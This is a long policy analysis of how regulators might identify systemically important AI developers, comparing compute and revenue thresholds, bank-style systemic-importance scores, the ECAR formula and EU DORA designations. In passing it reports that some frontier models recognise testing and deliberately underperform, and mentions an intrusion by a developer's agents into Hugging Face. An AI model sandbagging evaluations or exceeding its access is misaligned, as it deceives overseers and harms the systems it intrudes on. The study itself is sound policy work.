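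Developers use a growing share of training compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages once took about 1% of the compute, and by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10–20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Much of it goes to reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, and which can add a lot of capability per operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. Epoch expected later models to need more compute again, so the reversal may not last.

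Part of this objection no longer applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean the compute used before reinforcement learning, but the current legal definitions in all three states count reinforcement learning too. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by shifting compute to that later stage, though it still can by using compute more efficiently.

None of these thresholds counts the compute that a model uses when it runs, and no such remedy exists for that gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it works. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered o1-mini. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, likened the method to a 100,000-fold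 gain in efficiency, though o1 is his employer's product.

The compute available for running a model also depends more on the developer than on the model. A developer with many chips can run a model for longer on each problem, or run hundreds of copies on the same problem. Two developers could therefore train equally capable models with the same number of operations and still differ greatly in how much harm those models could do.

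Which compute counts toward the threshold is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or used in failed attempts. Suppose a developer uses 7×10²⁵ operations for the final run, 2×10²⁵ for an abandoned experiment and 2×10²⁵ to generate data. Its total is 7×10²⁵ if only the final run counts and 1.1×10²⁶ if all three count, and only the larger total makes it a frontier developer in California. The three states share their wording, but each has its own officials to interpret it. Compute would be even harder to count for models that keep learning after release, because their training has no clear end.

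Outsiders can seldom check which developers cross a compute threshold. Developers rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, and there are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Nobody outside the companies could therefore rank today's frontier developers by training compute with any confidence, whereas anyone can recompute Société Générale's systemic-importance score from published figures.

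### How revenue misleads

Unlike compute, revenue partly reflects use. A developer that sells a lot of AI services has many customers who would suffer if those services stopped. The state laws lose most of this advantage because they count the group's income from every source. Their revenue threshold is instead meant to separate companies that can afford the heavier duties from those that can't. According to AGORA's copy of the law, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of the upper tier, it must aim to cover "well-resourced" developers.

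A laboratory may therefore have an extremely capable model and stay in the lower tier if it is still doing research, gives the model away or uses it only internally. A laboratory whose only model was the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach would not have counted as large.

A conglomerate is the reverse case. Suppose it uses slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that turns out mediocre, perhaps because its engineers used the compute badly. Revenue from its other businesses would still put it in the upper tier.

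The thresholds also misclassify companies because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in February stays in the lower tier until the following January, which is a long time in an industry where a model like Fable 5 can reach a huge number of people within days.

The revenue threshold also stays fixed while the industry grows. A company whose revenue triples every year goes from $20 million to $540 million in three years. After four more years it takes in more than $40 billion, but its legal status is the same as when it crossed the threshold. The state laws have a single class above the threshold, whereas the bank scheme has five buckets above its cutoff.

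### Why lawmakers use thresholds anyway

The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows a model's training compute before it starts training. Governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, or even released it. Belfield argues that this is too late if the model can do serious harm or if someone might steal it.

The calculation is simple enough to do in advance:

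training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a company plans to run 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is about 1.04×10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold. The company can work this out before it switches the chips on, and a regulator with access to the data centre's records could roughly check the total afterwards.

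A compute threshold also costs little to administer. Belfield expected that only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost them little compared with the runs. Other developers can ignore the rules. Two years later, this still seems broadly right. Only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

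In Belfield's scheme, the compute threshold determines which training runs get a risk assessment and independent tests, and the tests then examine what the model can do. Belfield doesn't claim that compute measures danger. Filtering this way is easier than ranking, because the filter has to let through every model that matters but needn't put them in order. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were both above the threshold, both would be tested, even though GPT-4.5, the weaker model, took more compute.

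It is worse for the filter to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. Testing a harmless model wastes some of the developer's and the regulator's time, but no later step makes up for missing a dangerous one, since nobody is obliged to test it. Efficiency gains, distillation and compute at run time all make the filter more likely to miss dangerous models.

Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. He wrote in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1.

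A test for dangerous capabilities would be a more direct trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike compute thresholds, but they explain why this alternative is risky. Experts disagree about which capabilities should count and how to measure them. And if finding a dangerous capability triggered legal duties, a company would have a good reason not to test for one.

Some proposals nevertheless move toward using capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends regular outside assessments for developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it does not say what those thresholds should be. ARI would start with compute, which it calls an imperfect proxy because of efficiency gains. The regulator would then adopt a capability-based definition once a workable one exists.

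By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review whether the state's definitions still fit the frontier. It has to favour definitions that a company can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. A company can apply a compute threshold early and reasonably easily, but outsiders would find it hard to verify. The department can only make recommendations, so the thresholds stay where they are until the legislature changes the law. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that the act doesn't cover.

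### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to target companies first, as they often do in finance and insurance. Their July 2025 paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares AI developers with large financial institutions. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one AI system, an attack on it could make many other systems malfunction at once, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own. This is very close to what systemic importance means in the bank score, and a rule about individual models would be a clumsy way to address it.

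Some dangers come from the developer rather than from a particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice a saboteur among its staff, or quietly abolish the committee that oversees safety. Two models could also be more dangerous together than either is alone. For example, a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but lacks the skill.

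A practical advantage of regulating companies rather than models is that nobody has to define a "new" model. Developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, as Ball notes, and build new products by combining old models, so a rule that applies to each new model has to specify which of these changes count. Regulators can instead require companies to report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

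Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They could also cover any company with at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly what the American states have done. ARI proposes covering developers that have both trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

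A spending trigger would catch a well-funded laboratory with no sales, and because it would count planned spending, it would avoid the revenue test's delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. A developer might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

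Spending is still an input, and it shares some of compute's faults. It understates the importance of a company that gets more from each dollar. Accountants would have to decide how much of the spending on salaries and chips belongs to general-purpose AI, which gives a company near the threshold some ability to influence whether it crosses it. Spending also doesn't measure how many people depend on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case.

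### Three invented companies

The three companies below are invented to show how these triggers differ. The best-known developers would probably meet most of the triggers. All three invented companies offer their models in Europe and in the three American states, and each pays $1 million for 10²⁴ operations of training.

Alder is a research laboratory that relies on investors' money. Its model is among the most capable in the world, but only a few partners have access to it. Birch sells phone contracts and insurance, and has trained a rather poor model to answer its customers' questions. Cedar is a start-up that made its model by distilling a rival's frontier model. Cedar's model gets excellent results by running for a long time on each problem, and thousands of businesses have built products on it within a year.

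| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its only model | 3×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP | 6×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost of that compute, all in the past year | $300 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Revenue last year | $30 million | $80 billion | $150 million |
| Revenue this year | $40 million | $80 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $1.4 billion | $250 million | $400 million |

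This year, the triggers have the following results:

| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| State laws, lower tier: 10²⁶ FLOP | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| State laws, upper tier: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Revenue alone: $500 million | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| New York's 2025 version: a frontier model and $100 million in total compute costs | Caught | Caught | Missed |
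| ARI: 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year on research and development | Caught | Missed | Missed |

A thief who stole Alder's weights would have one of the most capable models in the world. If Cedar's service stopped, thousands of businesses would be in trouble. Hardly anyone outside Birch would notice if its model disappeared. Yet Birch is the only one of the three in the upper tier of the state laws, because its revenue from phone contracts and insurance counts toward the threshold.

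Alder would have been in the strictest class under New York's original act, which counted a company's spending on compute. When New York switched to California's revenue threshold, laboratories like Alder moved to the lower tier, which has lighter duties such as reporting serious incidents. The change made the two states' rules consistent but removed the part of New York's test that best identified well-funded laboratories without sales.

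None of the American triggers in the table covers Cedar. The European threshold covers it but puts it in the same class as Birch. Next year, Cedar's revenue for the previous calendar year will be three times the $500 million threshold, but the state laws still won't cover it, because revenue counts only for companies that have crossed the compute threshold. If lawmakers required either condition instead of both, the laws would cover Cedar next January, along with every other company that has $500 million in sales and has trained a general-purpose model, however weak.

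## What would the five bank categories measure in an AI developer?

Alder, the invented laboratory, matters because of what a thief could do with its model, while Cedar, the start-up, matters because thousands of businesses depend on it. The bank score can combine several such reasons because each of its five categories represents a different way a failing bank hurts others. To adapt each category to AI, a scorer would identify what causes the same kind of harm there and measure it.

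*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes six mechanisms borrowed from bank regulation. It follows the same principle of keeping a financial rule's function without copying its form. Copying the form would mean counting a developer's foreign debts and derivatives, which would describe little beyond its finances.

### Size

Size counts in banking partly because rivals struggle to take over a very large bank's business at short notice. For AI developers, the equivalent problem is spare computing capacity. Suppose a developer that answers 40% of all requests to frontier models fails, and its rivals' chips are busy 85% of the time. The rivals already serve the other 60% and could serve about 71% at full capacity (60 ÷ 0.85). The extra 11 percentage points would cover roughly a quarter of the failed developer's requests. If the failed developer had only 5% of the requests, its rivals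 could absorb more than three times its load.

Usage is therefore one indicator of size. A scorer could count the tokens (fragments of words) that a developer's models process in a year. This count would include free users, whom revenue leaves out, but it would give a token of idle chat the same weight as a token from a hospital's triage system.

The other candidate for measuring size is all the computing power a developer controls, whether it owns the chips or rents them. This includes computing used for experiments and internal models as well as customers' requests, so it would pick up a laboratory like Alder. The size category could split its weight equally between computing power, which measures what a developer could do, and usage, which measures what others would miss if the developer shut down. The cross-border category in the bank score splits its weight the same way between claims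 and liabilities.

Neither is as good a measure as total exposures. Loans, securities and commitments can all be measured in euros, and a bank's books have to balance, which helps auditors find mistakes. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounting identity to audit. Even an accurate token count is a poor measure of how much depends on the tokens.

### Interconnectedness

Banks lend to each other, so one bank's default weakens others. AI developers owe their rivals very little, and their important contracts are with customers and suppliers. The obvious indicator is the number of firms that use a developer's models for important work, weighted by firm size. The market is already concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business API access to language models in late 2025.

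Firms can also be linked without any contract between them. Two banks that have never done business can make the same bad loans at the same time if they use similar models to assess borrowers. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, describes this as a connection through shared decision-making. It found that the profits of large banks that adopt generative AI move together, while the effect among small banks was much weaker and often insignificant. But it identifies adopters by their mentions of generative AI, which is weak evidence of what models they run or what they use them for.

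Developers are linked to each other in similar ways. Mehta lists the channels a regulator could monitor:

- base architectures and saved versions of models that several laboratories share;
- overlapping training data;
- common chip and cloud providers;
- shared tests and software for running agents;
- tools from the same outside companies;
- staff who move between laboratories.

A warning would go off if, for example, the same way around safeguards worked at two or more laboratories within one reporting period.

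It is hard to turn any of this into a score for one firm. If four developers rent chips from the same cloud company and an outage stops them all, a scorer could assign each a quarter of the problem, but the firm they all depend on is the cloud company. Mehta's scheme partly addresses this by applying its strictest standards to major compute providers as well as laboratories. Similarity is even harder to score, because two models that share a weakness contribute equally to the resemblance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes systemic risk as having an individual and a collective dimension, and a firm-level score mostly measures the individual one.

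The bank score doesn't count the overlap between banks' portfolios either. But this gap probably matters more in AI, where a handful of models may make decisions for thousands of firms.

### Substitutability

The bank score's substitutability category uses market shares in custody, payments, underwriting and trading, on the reasoning that customers of a dominant provider will find it costlier to get the same service elsewhere. It doesn't measure how long customers would need to switch. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision isn't fully satisfied with the category and has said it will look for alternative methods that would let it drop the 500-point cap.

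Market share would be a worse proxy for substitutability in AI than in banking. A developer with 40% of the market for routine text summaries may be easy to replace if rivals have the capacity, because several of their models do it equally well. Another developer may have only 3% of the market but be the only one approved to work on a government's classified networks.

A scorer could measure switching more directly. For each critical customer, such as a hospital or a payment processor:

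excess downtime = time needed to switch − longest outage the customer can tolerate

A customer's excess downtime is the time it needs to replace a model minus the time it can manage without one, or zero if the result is negative. A payment processor that needs 20 days to test and approve a replacement model, and can manage without one for two, has 18 days of excess downtime. A retailer that needs five days and can wait a month has none. The scorer would then weight each customer's excess downtime by the customer's importance and add up the results.

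The formula should include tolerance for outages because many technology failures do little damage. Financial firms in the European Union reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% started with outside suppliers, and two-thirds of all incidents caused minor disruption or none. An outage at a supplier with many customers can therefore do little harm if it is short or the customers have prepared.

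This indicator's weakness is that customers would have to estimate their own switching times, and most have never tried. Changing the model behind a product may take an afternoon of programming, followed by weeks of checking that the new model doesn't make different mistakes. The Fable 5 suspension provides little evidence about switching times because it came only three days after launch. Customers who run a practice switch once a year would give much better estimates than those who guess.

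### Complexity

A complex bank takes longer and costs more to wind down. An AI developer is similarly complex if its own staff would need a long time to find out what its systems are doing and stop them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face ended, so this delay can be long even at a leading developer.

Autonomous agents are the main source of this kind of complexity, especially those a developer uses internally. Mehta limits his whole proposal to internal systems because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, most rules take effect only on release, and covering released products as well would regulate them twice. Possible indicators are what permissions agents have, how long they run between human checks, and how many of the developer's internal systems they can change.

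The number of agents matters less than whether they would all fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) adapts the standard formula for credit losses to a single agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The "blast radius" takes the place of the amount a bank has lent. Adding up expected harm over many agents gives the right average but hides the danger if they all run on the same model. If 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of doing harm on a given day and they fail independently, about one does harm each day, and the developer learns to deal with it. If they instead share a flaw that sets them all off together, the expected harm is the same, but nothing happens for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 do harm on the same day.

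Accountants have rules for what counts as a Level 3 asset, but there are no equivalent rules for what counts as an agent. A developer could describe the same software as one agent with ten helpers or as eleven agents. Permissions would be harder to relabel, because a system either can or can't change the code of a live product.

### Cross-border activity

When a bank fails, its foreign business spreads the losses to more countries. The closest equivalents for an AI developer are its foreign users and the data centres it uses abroad.

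An AI developer's home government could also cut off foreign users on purpose. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, warned in autumn 2026 about the financial sector's dependence on technology providers outside Europe. Such dependence can worsen the effects of a geopolitical crisis, according to *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*, a Cypriot news report from Politis. Data centres in Europe may offer little protection. A French bank whose requests go to a data centre near Paris can still lose its service if the US government orders an American developer to stop providing it.

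Foreign usage should therefore probably carry more weight than foreign infrastructure. The usage measure also needs to account for what people do with the model, because a count of users alone would raise a developer's score far more for ten million people asking for recipes than for a foreign tax authority with a few thousand staff.

The bank indicators record where a bank's debtors and creditors are, which is largely where its failure would do damage. But an AI model can cause harm in countries where its developer has no customers. A thief in one country could use a stolen model to attack a power company in another, and neither country would appear in the developer's usage figures.

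The table below sets out the whole translation.

| Category | Harm in banking | Possible indicators for an AI developer | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Rivals can't quickly take over the business | Tokens processed; computing power the developer controls | A common unit that auditors can check |
| Interconnectedness | Losses spread through contracts | Firms that use the models for important work, weighted by size; use of shared suppliers | Links through similar models, which no single firm owns |
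| Substitutability | Customers can't get the service elsewhere | Excess downtime of critical customers | Figures from the firm's own books |
| Complexity | Winding the firm down takes longer | Agents' permissions, their time between human checks, and the internal systems they can change | Settled definitions |
| Cross-border activity | Losses reach more countries, and authorities must coordinate | Foreign usage; computing power abroad | Harm to countries without customers |

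### Dangerous capability

None of the five categories measures the harm people could do if they stole or misused a developer's best model. The bank score covers only the harm caused when a bank stops paying or stops operating.

A scorer could add capability as a sixth category. The main argument is that the damage from theft or misuse depends largely on what the model can do, so a score without capability would make Alder look unimportant. Adding the category would also put every developer through the same tests each year, so none could avoid a bad result by not testing for it.

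But averaging would dilute the result. The invented figures below cover a sample of ten developers, so the mean score is 1,000 basis points. Alder alone has a fifth of the sample's dangerous capability.

| | Alder | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 800 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 50 | 1,200 |
| Substitutability | 50 | 1,000 |
| Complexity | 600 | 400 |
| Cross-border activity | 50 | 900 |
| Dangerous capability | 2,000 | 400 |
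| Score with five categories | 310 | 760 |
| Score with six categories | 592 | 700 |

Adding the sixth category nearly doubles Alder's score, yet Alder still ranks below Cedar and far below the mean. Its lack of customers lowers its average across the categories but would not reduce the harm if its model were stolen.

Capability also doesn't divide into shares. If three developers' models get 80, 80 and 90 questions right on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, their shares of the total are 32%, 32% and 36%. The third model's ten extra correct answers might be the ones that matter for building a weapon, in which case only its developer has the dangerous capability. Test results are also less reliable than counts of tokens or euros. Mehta notes evidence that some frontier models recognise when someone is testing them and can deliberately underperform.

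Keeping capability outside the score seems better for these reasons. A regulator could apply the strictest oversight to any developer with a high score or a model that has a specified dangerous capability. The disadvantage is that someone must then define the capability and decide when a model has it, and developers would dispute the decision. A sixth category for capability would need the same tests, but an error in them would affect a developer's treatment less.

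### The "Systemically Important AI Institution"

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, modelled one part of his July 2026 proposal directly on the G-SIB list. A laboratory would become a Systemically Important AI Institution (SIAI) if its failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the wider AI sector because of its "capability footprint, compute concentration, or downstream integration". Its safety requirements would grow with its overall footprint, regardless of the risk of any single model.

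The three grounds correspond roughly to dangerous capability, size and interconnectedness. A developer needs to meet only one of them, so Alder could qualify on capability and Cedar on integration, with no averaging across the three. The paper doesn't define indicators for the grounds or give weights, a cutoff or a sample, so two regulators could use it to draw up quite different lists.

It does offer a formula for individual models. Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

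ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous system in the sector for A and the most widely deployed for R.

Mehta works through the case of an invented "Model X", an agent that about 400 researchers use inside a laboratory. Training it took 3×10²⁶ FLOP. It can use many tools and work on long tasks but has no right to deploy code on its own, so A is 0.70. Reach would be very low for a purely internal model, but this one writes to a software pipeline that feeds the laboratory's products, so R is 0.15. The result is:

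3×10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15×10²⁵ weighted FLOP

The laboratory has only partly disclosed which tools the model can reach, so A could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85 and R from 0.10 to 0.25. The regulator would therefore replace the figure above with about 6.4×10²⁵, which comes from taking the top of both ranges. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5×10²⁵, so Model X falls into it because of the laboratory's incomplete disclosure. A firm-level score could adopt this clever feature by giving a developer that withheld data the highest plausible value.

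Two other measures affect the treatment of Model X. The first is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for the laboratory's own staff and for testers with limited access. Model X has 1,680 hours, or 588 after weighting, against a minimum of 1,000. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and Model X scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. These two measures mostly concern the likelihood of a failure, while ECAR concerns the damage. Mehta keeps them separate rather than combining everything into one number. All the thresholds are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiments.

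ECAR covers three of the bank categories in some form, using compute for size, autonomy for complexity and reach for interconnectedness. It leaves out substitutability and foreign use. It measures dangerous capability mainly through compute, which is a flawed proxy.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a model with hardly any reach scores close to zero however capable it is. Mehta would address this by setting a small minimum R for any model above a certain level of capability, but he doesn't say how small, and the choice can determine the ranking. Suppose Alder's model has an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.02, while Cedar's has 0.5 and 0.2. Alder's ECAR is then 4.8×10²⁴ and Cedar's is 6×10²⁴, so Cedar ranks higher. With a minimum R of 0.1, Alder's rises to 2.4×10²⁵, four times Cedar's.

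The proposal also adds up ECAR across the SIAI laboratories to track how fast the whole sector is advancing, but it gives no rule for combining one laboratory's models into a score for that laboratory. If a regulator added up each developer's figures, a developer with a single model at 6×10²⁵ would tie with one that has six models at 10²⁵ each. If the regulator counted only each developer's highest figure, the first developer would score six times as high as the second.

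Mehta acknowledges that banks spent decades building up regulatory reporting before anyone could measure how interconnected they were, and that the equivalent measurements for AI don't exist yet. He also anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers may provide false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He answers that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, but it means ECAR is more a research proposal than a ready method of ranking.

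Chin and colleagues' paper on loss of control goes less far. It cites the G-SIB buckets as a precedent for treating concentration as a danger in itself. They worry that when many decisions pass from people to a few similar models, those models will share the same mistakes, whereas people's mistakes were scattered. They suggest that society might impose obligations on AI companies that increase with each company's systemic importance, and might also support new competitors. They propose no indicators or formula for systemic importance, so neither paper contains a full score for firms.

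### Two lists already in law

European law already has two sets of criteria for deciding which AI models or technology companies are systemically important. One is for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also lists the number of business and end users and the model's level of autonomy.

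The annex doesn't weight its criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission could designate a model with modest compute and many users, or the reverse. This flexibility would let it deal with a case like Cedar's for the right reason. But it also means that, unlike a bank, which can calculate its score, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies. Nor can outsiders check whether the Commission treats two developers alike. Since the annex applies to individual models, a developer with ten middling models might never attract the Commission's attention.

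The other list comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risks in finance that has applied since January 2025. It lets the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT) as critical and oversee them directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the ESAs consider a supplier's systemic importance, its role in supporting critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. These criteria are nearly the same as the bank score's interconnectedness and substitutability categories, applied to technology companies.

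The ESAs start with registers in which financial firms list their contracts for technology services. The European Commission's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 1* (2024) describes how they then filter the suppliers in two steps. A supplier must normally meet every criterion in the first step before the ESAs assess it against further criteria. The European Commission (2024) explains in the regulation's preamble that it chose this method because there are so many suppliers and customers to sort through.

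Two of the first-step criteria are shares, like the indicators in the bank score. According to the European Commission's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2* (2024), the authorities calculate the share of financial firms in each category that rely on a supplier for critical or important functions, and the share of the category's total assets that those firms hold. The two shares can differ widely. One supplier might serve 30% of banks, which together hold 4% of all bank assets, while another serves 3% of banks, which together hold 40%.

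In the bank score, a high result in one category can make up for a low one in another. DORA's first step doesn't allow this, so a supplier that only a few giant banks use could drop out early. An AI regulator that copied this step would risk excluding developers like Alder before looking at what their models can do. But the two shares would work well for AI developers. Regulators of hospitals, power grids or public administration could calculate them using beds or electricity supplied in place of assets.

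The table below compares the main criteria of the three schemes, matched to the bank categories.

| | ECAR | Annex XIII | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Training compute | Compute, parameters, training data | None |
| Interconnectedness | Reach | Business and end users | Share of financial firms, and of their assets, that depend on the supplier |
| Substitutability | None | None | Ease of replacement |
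| Complexity | Autonomy | Autonomy | None |
| Cross-border activity | None | None | None |
| Applies to | A model | A model | A supplier |

The ESAs announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Accenture. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as ranging from cloud and data centre companies to network operators and providers of technology made for finance.

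No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Google develops frontier models, but the entity on the list is its European cloud subsidiary, whereas the bank score covers the whole group. The cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, so a bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud may appear in the registers mainly as a customer of Microsoft. OpenAI's importance to European finance could then grow for some time before the shares reflected it.

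Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said in December 2026 that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria for the list in future, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. He gave no date. He also said that AI companies were interested in joining, which is surprising because joining brings direct supervision.

One possible reason is that developers already face many of the same demands from their customers. In July 2026 the ESAs set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks of frontier AI. Their statement placed no new legal duties on developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. But DORA requires financial firms to include terms on audits, incident reports and continuity plans in their contracts with technology suppliers. A developer with hundreds of financial customers may hope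 that one official examination would satisfy most of them.

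## What data would a scorer need, and how could it be collected in confidence?

Calculating a bank's score takes only division and averaging, but getting comparable figures is much harder. AI developers have no common reporting form, and the reports they already file would supply only a few of the numbers a composite score needs.

### How a bank's figures reach the scorer

The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) run to about 55 pages and accompany a single Excel worksheet that every bank in the sample completes. Each item has a permanent code, so analysts can follow it from year to year even if its row moves. A bank that enters a zero must confirm that it has no such activity, so that the zero isn't mistaken for an unknown value. Banks must also mark their estimates and explain how they made them. If any component of an indicator is missing,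 the worksheet doesn't calculate that indicator.

Each bank sends its worksheet to its own supervisor rather than to the Basel Committee, and national authorities validate the figures before the Committee uses them. Parts of the exercise are voluntary in some countries, but if a bank doesn't report a value, supervisors must estimate it from public information.

Banks close their books at different times of year, so the Committee uses each bank's data from the year-end closest to December. It also publishes one set of exchange rates for converting the final indicators to euros.

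American banks report the data used to calculate their surcharges on a form called the FR Y-15, or Systemic Risk Report. The March proposal to revise the American rules would also change this form, according to the Federal Reserve's summary, *GSIB-Regulatory Capital Rule*. Banks would report averages for some indicators that they now measure on a single date, and the Federal Reserve would amend other items to make reporting more consistent.

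### What the public can check

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to publish at least the 13 indicators if they have total exposures above €200 billion, were G-SIBs the previous year, or were added to the sample by supervisors. They must normally publish within four months of their year-end. Some banks above €200 billion are outside the main sample, and the Committee leaves their figures out of the totals.

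In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *EBA updates data used for the identification of global systemically important institutions* (2025) announced a single collection of figures for 32 institutions, so readers don't have to search through each bank's reports.

| Published | Confidential unless a bank or authority publishes it |
|---|---|
| Each large bank's 13 indicators | The components of each indicator |
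| The sample totals | Ancillary indicators, which supervisors may use to override a score |
| The G-SIBs' scores, the cutoff and the buckets | Monthly and daily averages of some indicators |
| The reporting instructions | Banks' comments on their estimates |

A small working group of the Committee sees the confidential data with the banks' names attached. The public can therefore check the arithmetic but not most of the data behind it. For example, anyone can confirm that Société Générale's €642 billion of cross-jurisdictional claims is 2.42% of the sample total, but checking the €642 billion itself requires access to the bank's records.

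The figures a bank publishes must exactly match those it gave its supervisor. If it restates them, it has to submit a revised worksheet by the end of July. This prevents a bank from giving different numbers to investors and the scorer.

### What counts as a payment

Payments activity sounds like a simple indicator, but the Basel Committee needs five dense paragraphs to define it. A bank reports the gross value of the cash payments it sent during the year in 12 currencies. It counts payments through large-value payment systems, the networks that banks use for big transfers, and payments that another bank sends on its behalf. The instructions then settle the awkward cases:

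- Payments that the bank receives don't count, and neither do payments between parts of the same group.
- The bank's own payments count as well as those it makes for customers.
- Payments that go only through retail systems don't count, but they do if they later pass through a large-value system.
- A payment doesn't count if the customer is a direct member of the payment system and uses its own identification code.

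Suppose a bank sends €10 billion in a day, €1 billion of it to its own subsidiaries, and receives €8 billion from other banks. Its payments activity for the day is €9 billion. If the instructions allowed it to subtract what it received from other banks, its payments activity would be €1 billion.

Banks still have some room to report differently. A bank may use either the trade date or the settlement date, provided it is consistent, and it may convert foreign payments at daily or average exchange rates. A bank that can't separate out payments within its own group may report a figure it knows is too high, with a comment. The definition also keeps changing. Starting with the end-2026 exercise, payments in Swedish kronor will no longer count towards the indicator.

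### What would count as a token

No such instructions exist for AI developers. The invented figures below show how much two honest accountants' counts of the tokens one developer's models processed in a month could differ.

| Kind of use | Trillion tokens | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text from the developer's own customers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Repeated text for which the model reuses earlier calculations | 60 | 0 | 60 |
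| Answers that customers see | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning that customers don't see | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Requests through a cloud company that resells the model | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Use by the developer's own staff and agents | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 250 | 50 | 250 |

Every exclusion in the narrow count is defensible. Repeated text takes little computation to process, the cloud company may report the resold tokens itself, and no customer would be affected if the developer's internal use stopped. But if the other developers in the sample report 750 trillion tokens between them, this developer scores 625 basis points on the narrow count and 2,500 on the broad count.

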